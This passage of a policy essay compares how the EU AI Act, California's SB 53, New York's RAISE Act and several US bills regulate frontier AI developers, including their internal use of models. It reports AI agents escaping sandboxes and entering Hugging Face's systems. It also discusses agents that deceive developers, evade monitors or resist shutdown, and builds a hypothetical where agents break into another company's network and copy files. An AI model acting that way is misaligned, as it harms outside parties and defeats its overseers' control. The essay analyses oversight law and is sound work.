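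The policy analyst Sam Hammond, whom Ball was criticising, replied beneath the post that he also preferred rules on conduct to the European approach. But he thought this had little bearing on whether governments should also single out a few frontier developers for oversight. That seems right. A law against fraud protects a bank's customers without regulating AI, but it doesn't set out how a developer should isolate an agent in training. Punishment after a disaster is also weak protection, because the company responsible might be unable to pay for the damage.

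### Training compute, capability and spending

If lawmakers want duties to apply only to frontier developers, they need a trigger, which is a test of who has to comply. There are three main candidates.

| Trigger | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Developers can estimate it before they start | Small models that gain ability by reasoning for longer |
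| Measured capability | It is closest to the danger | Abilities the developer has avoided testing for |
| Company spending | It covers security and internal use, whichever model is involved | Small developers, and foreign ones whose accounts a regulator can't inspect |

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, originally covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Legislators later added a condition that the computing cost at least $100 million. The threshold was a rough way to pick out the next generation of models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say no research had shown that models above it were especially dangerous.

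In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Such a model does better on many tasks the longer it reasons, but the computing power it uses to reason doesn't count as training. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A developer could also have dozens of such models work together, and the threshold would apply to each one separately.

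Even counting the computing power used in training is difficult. Post-training once used about 1% of the total, but by 2025 observers put its share at 10% to 20%. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ for pre-training and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for post-training. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, so the model is covered only if post-training counts. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count failed runs and the computing power other models used to generate training data. Developers could arrange their training to stay just below the threshold. A fixed threshold will also gradually cover quite ordinary models as computing becomes cheaper.

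A trigger based on capability would avoid these problems because it would depend directly on whether a model can do something dangerous. But it would reward developers for not finding out. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that a test will bring its model under rules that cost $200 million to follow. Running the test then has an expected cost of $60 million. Dangerous abilities and tendencies may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, and experts disagree about which results should cause alarm.

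Lawmakers could fix the incentive by requiring the test or having outsiders run it, but they would still need some other trigger to decide which companies have to be tested. Capability is therefore more useful for deciding what safeguards a model needs once a company is covered, which is how developers' own safety frameworks use it. Another advantage of capability is that a government can test a foreign open-weight model without anyone's permission, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, whereas it can't easily check the developer's spending or training records.

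### The proposal to regulate large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on spending. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research has to aim at general abilities across many fields, so a company that only makes software for reading X-rays would be exempt. They offer the $1 billion figure as an illustration.

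One argument for regulating companies rather than models is that some dangers have little to do with any particular model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to vet new employees, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to prevent such failures. A law about models would not cover any of this.

A law that applies to companies also doesn't have to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain their models, and requiring a full safety report after each small change would be excessive. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in any of its models, and on what it has done about them. It would also report big decisions in between. Under such a rule, OpenAI, as a covered company, would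 have had to report what it found in Internal Model 1 even though it never meant to release the model.

Bank supervision is a precedent for applying rules to AI companies. Regulators supervise banks because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A hosted model is more like a financial product than a medicine, since the developer can change it at any time and an intruder can compromise it. Regulators approve drugs individually because a manufacturer's later actions don't usually make a medicine more dangerous once it has left the factory.

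The two authors leave open what covered companies would have to do. The law could require only disclosure, or go as far as the constant inspections that nuclear power stations face. Between these, it might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions.

A company might try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting in two, so that each half spends $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. The split would also be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier.

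Their treatment of smaller developers is less satisfying. The spending test might miss the developer of a model that is well behind the frontier but could still help someone make a biological weapon. They accept this and say they have no very good answer to it. Strict limits on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close international cooperation. A competitor that trains on a leading model's answers could also build a dangerously capable model for much less than $1 billion. And as spending on AI rises, a fixed spending threshold will cover more companies, much as a fixed computing threshold would, though lawmakers can track company budgets more easily than training methods.

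The spending trigger therefore works much better for accidents, theft and misuse inside the largest developers than for the spread of cheap models. Lawmakers could combine triggers. Ball and Ramakrishnan, for example, consider a law that applies to any company that has trained at least one model above 10²⁶ operations and regulates the company's activities as a whole.

### When weak rules for deployers backfire

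A rule that applies only to deployers can also change what developers do. An article in Fast Company Middle East compares it to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but sets no requirements for their suppliers. The suppliers may then check less carefully because they know the restaurants must. The article's author co-wrote a study of this problem, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* recently published.

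*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a game between a developer and a deployer that adapts the developer's model. In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero, and the game has four steps.

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the deployer or both.
2. The two firms agree how to divide the revenue.
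3. The developer raises safety to a level g.
4. The deployer sees g and either raises safety further, to a final level s, or walks away, in which case neither firm earns anything.

In the paper's model, each firm maximizes profit and always obeys the rules. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each extra improvement costs more than the last. In the simplest case, revenue is s, the developer's cost is g² and the deployer's cost is (s − g)². If they share revenue equally, the developer earns s/2 − g² and the deployer earns s/2 − (s − g)².

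Without any rule, the deployer adds 0.25 to the developer's level of safety, because beyond that point more safety costs the deployer more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer chooses 0.25 for the same reason. Final safety is 0.5, and each firm receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625 on safety, for a profit of about 0.188.

Suppose the regulator requires the deployer's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly less than the firms would have achieved anyway. If the developer does nothing, the deployer has to raise safety from zero to 0.49 by itself. This costs the deployer 0.240 and earns it 0.245, so it is just worth doing. The developer pays nothing and earns 0.245, which is more than before. It therefore stops investing in safety, and the product ends up less safe than it would have been without the rule.

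The table applies the paper's formulas to several rules, with the revenue always shared equally.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the deployer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.38 for the deployer | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 1 for the deployer | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
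| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the deployer | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With these numbers, any minimum for the deployer between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and the weakest reduces safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer prefers to carry on as before. In the paper's own version of the 0.49 case, the firms also renegotiate their shares, and the developer ends up with about 88% of the revenue. Final safety is again 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will backfire however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets some of it. They also found the effect in simulations where the firms invested in performance as well as safety.

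A strict rule for the deployer alone doesn't backfire, but it leaves the deployer with no profit. The pair of rules in the last row doubles safety and makes both firms better off than they were without rules. The firms couldn't reach that result just by promising it, because once the developer had raised safety to 0.5, the deployer would do better to add only 0.25 and earn 0.313, leaving the developer with 0.125. A rule for both firms lets each one invest without worrying that the other will do less than it promised.

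The model gives good reason to be suspicious of weak rules for deployers, but it doesn't measure the effects of any real law. It assumes that customers can recognise safety and will pay for it, and it leaves out harm to people who aren't customers. It also assumes that the deployer can make up for anything the developer fails to do. That is roughly true of some problems, such as wrong answers about medicines, which both the developer and a hospital can reduce. But a hospital can do nothing to prevent theft of the developer's AI weights, so a rule for hospitals wouldn't lead the developer to guard them less carefully.

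For problems that both firms can reduce, a regulator would still need to know whether its rule was too weak. That depends on how safe the products would have been without the rule, which nobody can observe once the rule is in force.

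## How current and proposed laws divide duties between developers and deployers

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States already give developers some duties that deployers don't have. Most of these duties begin when a developer releases a model, but some also apply while the developer is testing the model or using it internally.

The word "deploy" has two meanings in these laws. In the EU's AI Act, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as a bank that uses one to assess loans. In California's law and the leading federal bill, a developer deploys a model by making it available to others. A bank that only uses a model doesn't deploy it in this second sense, and has almost no duties under either text.

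### The EU's separate rules for models and systems

The AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for AI systems in sensitive uses. It defines the provider as the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market.

The EU AI Act's strictest class of general-purpose models, those with systemic risk, covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to such capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products people build on the model. Article 51 presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

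Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, including by attacking it as an adversary would, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a provider from any of these duties.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers developers one way to show that they comply. Developers that don't sign must show compliance by other means. Signatories must write a safety framework that covers biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

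These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, test a model, require the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The rules on high-risk systems affect deployers more directly. The Act lists assessing the creditworthiness of natural persons as a high-risk use, so a bank that lends to small businesses would be covered when it assesses a sole trader but probably not a limited company. The bank's own controls already come close to meeting some of the duties in Article 26, including human oversight. The bank must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them.

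The bank can take on far more than this without meaning to. Under Article 25, an organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If the bank used an ordinary chatbot to assess sole traders for loans, the bank would have to manage the system's risks, write its technical documentation and check that it met the Act's standards. That seems fair, because the chatbot's maker may not know that anyone uses it for lending. To do this well, the bank would need information about the underlying model, and Article 53 helps by requiring the model's provider to describe its capabilities and limits to companies that build on it.

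In 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Frontier developers will have had their main duties for 28 months before the bank has to follow Article 26.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

A hospital that trains a downloaded model on its own records may take on a developer's duties, depending on how much computing power it uses. Under a rough test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the hospital becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the hospital would have to use more than 10²⁵. If it cannot find out or estimate the original figure for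 a model with systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of the Act's threshold for such models, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Hardly any modifier will come close to this threshold, because even removing a model's safeguards can take only a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it. The test rightly excludes the hospital, but the amount of computing power a change uses is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is.

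Williams, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that people who modify a model can make it more dangerous by improving its abilities or weakening its safeguards, which can defeat rules that apply only to the original developer. But these modifiers are so numerous and varied that direct rules for all of them would be hard to enforce and could discourage useful work. Williams and colleagues expect that governments will need to make original developers reduce the risks of later modification, for instance by limiting which changes customers can make. They think direct rules for modifiers may also be justified where a modifier could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

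That division is practical for a hosted model, because the host can inspect a customer's training examples and test the resulting model. The developer of an open-weight model has to do its part before publishing the weights.

California's law is even more lenient toward companies that modify existing models. It covers a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a frontier model, including any further training they apply to an earlier model. But because the definition refers to the computing power that the person has used, a company that slightly modifies someone else's very large model probably doesn't become a frontier developer.

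### Whether the EU's Act covers a model that never reaches the market

The AI Act is much less clear about a powerful model that its developer keeps to itself. There are two plausible readings.

On the narrow reading, the Act doesn't apply. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before that point. It makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but this means planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, and an agent's accidental escape from a sandbox would fit that description poorly.

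The broad reading relies on other parts of the text. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory explanation, exempts models used for purely internal processes only if those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Under the Commission's guidelines, using a model internally can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product for others, and a model's lifecycle begins with its main pre-training run.

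Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so the narrow reading seems stronger for a model that researchers only experiment with. The broad reading becomes much stronger if employees use the model to write or run a product that the company sells in Europe. If a developer uses one model for both purposes, it would be risky to assume that the research exemption covers everything. The question will remain open until the Commission or a court decides a case.

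The ambiguity matters less when a developer intends to sell a model in Europe, because the developer will eventually have to comply with Article 55 and needs to collect most of the evidence beforehand. It matters most for models like OpenAI's Internal Model 1, which might never reach the stage at which the duties clearly begin.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 avoids this problem by covering a developer as soon as it starts training a large enough model. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

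*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), as copied in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the EU's strictest rules for models but wouldn't count as frontier in California. Developers have additional duties if they and their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

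These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses risks from its internal use of frontier models, including the risk that a model evades its overseers. It must also cover the security of unreleased weights. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use. Before or when it releases a new model, it must publish a report on the model's risks and how far outsiders helped assess them.

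SB 53 lets the state enforce safety frameworks that used to be voluntary. A company can still rewrite its framework, but has to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Breaking the framework, making misleading statements about it or failing to report an incident can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

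The state may not learn much from the reports about accidents inside a company. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Loss of control and theft of model weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A developer would therefore not have to report the theft of a frontier model under this part of the law if nobody had yet been hurt.

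One part of the definition requires no injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour. That would catch some of the most worrying incidents early. But developers have to judge whether the risk has increased enough to report, and they will probably disagree about how much is enough.

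SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. This could matter a great deal for internal use, because employees may be the only people who know about a problem. The public will learn less, because state law exempts the incident reports and risk summaries from public records requests. However, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about incidents every year from 2027.

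New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators passed a stricter version in 2025, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended act uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. The main differences are that developers have 72 hours to report an incident, a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

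Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a guide to a federal bill the Democratic congresswoman helped write, groups SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as closely related frontier safety laws. Their similarity makes it easier for a developer to comply with all three, but it also means a gap in one may appear in the others.

### Federal policy in December 2026

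The United States has no general federal law on frontier models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asked agencies to design a voluntary testing programme. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that developers will be able to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. It also covers defence against attacks, and the Miami Herald reports that it sets up a voluntary clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity.

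On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures could help address risks from companies' internal use of their models, because the auditor may see problems inside the company that a test before release would miss. But the accord is voluntary, so a company could abandon it without breaking the law.

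The government has some older powers, including export controls. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. This is consistent with Fast Company Middle East's account that Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using two models. Export controls can restrict who receives a model, including foreign employees, but they are poorly suited to stopping a dangerous test run only by American staff.

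In November 2026, Democrats won majorities in both houses of the Congress that convenes in January 2027. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), several kinds of AI rules have support in both parties, but divided government makes any particular law uncertain. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

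Developers have proposed rules too. In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a transparency law that would cover only the largest developers. They would have to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and lying about whether they followed the framework would be illegal. Anthropic later supported SB 53, which contains similar duties. The company already published documents of this kind, so such a law would require little change from it and could force less open competitors to publish them too. This is a reason to compare the proposal with what outsiders want, such as independent audits and a power to stop dangerous work, though it doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

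### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) reaches further into a developer's internal work than any other bill. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it with Trahan and four other members from both parties, and his office announced it on 23 July (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's rules on safety frameworks closely follow the state laws. The bill keeps much of this, including the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and regular summaries of the risks of internal use, but adds three levels of duty.

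| Developer | Who belongs to this level | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained a model above the threshold, or started to | Report incidents; publish a report on each new model |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; have an outside audit every year |
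| Very large | Over the past 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Let a licensed outside organisation assess whether its precautions are good enough, including for internal use |

The annual audit checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The licensed assessor has the harder job of judging whether the precautions are adequate. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risks. This would stop an assessor from demanding zero risk, but nobody can yet estimate either the benefits or the risks with much confidence. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could use that expectation to justify substantial risk.

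The definition of an incident is much broader than California's. It includes any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no harm results, and any theft of the weights. The developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

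The bill doesn't define loss of control, so a developer couldn't be sure whether to report an agent that briefly went online without permission and then stopped. Under a broad interpretation, OpenAI might have had to report what one of its teams saw in May 2026, two months before its agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Regulators could also receive so many reports of trivial escapes that they miss a serious one. A rule could solve much of this problem by defining the term to cover, for example, any agent that gains access to a computer outside the company.

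The fines are larger than California's because each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that reported an incident 30 days late could owe up to $30 million, compared with at most $1 million in California if a court treated the delay as one violation.

Section 8 would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", a power that no state law in this group seems to provide. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding that the danger remained. If the danger left no time to warn the developer, the secretary could act without doing so. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and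 violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its answers. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not apply to a stranger running a stolen copy.

An order requires a present or impending catastrophic risk, on the same scale as in California: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This high standard protects developers from a secretary who wants to punish a company for political reasons, although a determined secretary might still stretch the definition. But the government may also have no power to stop a test after a fairly minor break-in, even if the same weakness could lead to a major one.

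The bill would stop states from adding their own duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. It is aimed partly at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could still regulate organisations that use AI, while the federal government would mostly supervise developers. That division is sensible because states already regulate much of what banks and hospitals do. It would be less sensible if federal supervision turned out to be weak, since states could no longer make up for it.

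*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also widen incident reporting and add audits for developers whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

### The American AI Security Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

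Two other bills focus on later stages of a model's life. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require a government review before release. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model and information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

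The review would protect the public better than a developer's own judgement would. The agency also has secret information about weapons and cyberattacks that private testers lack. But the review comes just before release, so it has the weakness METR pointed out in 2025. A model the company never planned to release also wouldn't need a review.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require some companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would apply to a company that offers such a system to others, for example through a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

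This could include some very large deployers. A software company that sold a coding assistant built on someone else's model would be covered if the assistant brought in enough money. The company could cut off its own customers, but it couldn't switch off the underlying model, which would run on the host's computers. Regulators would therefore have to write different requirements for the deployer and the host.

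After an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown or a smaller measure, such as suspending some accounts. In writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether users could move to a backup or an earlier version of the system, because a sudden shutdown could harm a hospital, for example, more than the fault that prompted it. A company that ignored an order could owe up to $20 million a day.

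Incidents under the bill include a system interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal that its developer and operator didn't intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. But none of these counts as an incident if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exemption makes sense for a contained experiment, but less so for a test that goes wrong and affects outsiders.

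The FRONTIER Act would make the commerce secretary's orders the only federal way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, while the Kill Switch Act would let a different secretary shut systems down after an incident. If both bills passed, Congress would have to reconcile them.

According to Crowell & Moring, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would go further by pausing advanced AI development until the government had created a safety agency. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the government write standards for organisations that use AI agents. That bill is more relevant to deployers, since a standard on agents' permissions would help the bank far more than a rule on protecting model weights.

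### Britain and China

Britain has no law specifically on frontier models. The AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with developers, so it needs a developer's cooperation to see an unreleased model and can't order the developer to stop using it. China has compulsory rules, but its main measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services for the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they don't cover a purely internal model, though general laws on cybersecurity and data still apply. China may therefore regulate a developer's internal tests of a frontier model less specifically than California does.

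### One break-in under each law

A single case, loosely based on the Hugging Face incident, helps show the differences. Suppose a developer has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost of $300 million. It earns $2 billion a year from other models it sells in Europe and the United States, but it doesn't plan to release this one. During an internal security test, agents running on the model escape from their sandbox, enter another company's systems and copy private files. The damage comes to $5 million, and nobody is injured.

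The answers for the bills assume that Congress has passed them and that their duties have begun.

| Law or policy | Is the model covered? | Is a report due? | Who may order a stop? | Does a deployer have a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not, if only researchers use it; arguable if it supports a product | Only if the model is covered and the harm is serious enough | The Commission, if the model is covered | No |
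| California's SB 53 | Yes | Probably not, unless the model also deceived its developer | Nobody under this law | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably yes | Uncertain; within 72 hours if so | Probably nobody | No |
| Executive order and White House accord | Only if the developer chooses | No legal duty | Nobody | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | Probably yes, within 72 hours | The commerce secretary, but only if the risk is catastrophic and imminent | No |
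| American AI Security Act (bill) | Apparently not before a planned release | Apparently not | Apparently nobody at this stage | Apparently not |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Uncertain | Uncertain; within 15 days if so | The homeland security secretary, if it counts as an incident | No, since nobody has deployed this model |

In the EU, a report would be due only after a "serious incident", which includes death, serious harm to property, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. Copying private files might qualify if they contained personal data. The Code of Practice is clearer for companies that have signed it, giving them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But these deadlines don't apply if the Act doesn't cover the model. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model is easier to apply to one on the market than to one being tested internally. For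 an internal test, the Commission could more plausibly require the developer to reduce the risk.

In California, the break-in alone probably wouldn't lead to a report, because it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The outcome could change if the agents had lied to the developer or hidden their activity from its monitors, though the developer might argue that it had designed the test to bring out such behaviour. That argument would be weak if the test was meant only to find out whether agents could exploit software flaws. The developer's next summary of internal risks might still mention the break-in, but SB 53 doesn't require the summary to list every accident.

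The FRONTIER Act is clearest on reporting. An agent that enters a stranger's computers against its developer's wishes seems to be a straightforward case of lost control, though the bill doesn't define the term. An order to stop is less certain. Five million dollars is 0.5% of the bill's threshold for property damage, so the secretary would need evidence that something much worse was about to happen. That evidence might be easier to find if, for example, the agents had entered a power company's network.

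The AI Kill Switch Act could cover a model that its developer uses only internally, but the text leaves this unclear. The bill defines a covered company by the systems it offers to others, so an unreleased model wouldn't by itself bring its developer within the bill. But if the developer's other products do, the shutdown duty refers to "a covered technology of such covered entity". The definition of covered technology depends only on the cost of computing, so it could include the unreleased model. The bill's sponsors could remove the doubt by mentioning internal use, as the FRONTIER Act does.

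The other question is whether the break-in happened during structured testing. Under the bill, red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, which plainly excludes another company's live network. The developer could argue that the whole run was still "other structured testing", a term the bill doesn't define. A court might well reject that argument, because otherwise a company could avoid the law by calling any dangerous activity a test. But it would be safer for the bill to state that the exemption ends when a system leaves its test environment.

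The deployer column is almost empty because no deployer has the model. The company whose files the agents copied may have duties under other laws. Under the EU's data protection rules, for instance, it would normally have to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours, unless the breach was unlikely to put people at risk. In some places, the victim could therefore have a clearer duty to report the break-in than the developer whose agents carried it out.

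The victim might also want compensation. Ordinary computer-crime laws often depend on a person's intent, so they are awkward to apply when nobody told the agents to break in. Crowell & Moring describes two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. In this case the developer was also the operator, so whom to sue would be fairly clear. Dividing liability would be harder if a bank's agent attacked someone, because the bank might have given it too much access and the developer might have trained it to ignore its limits.
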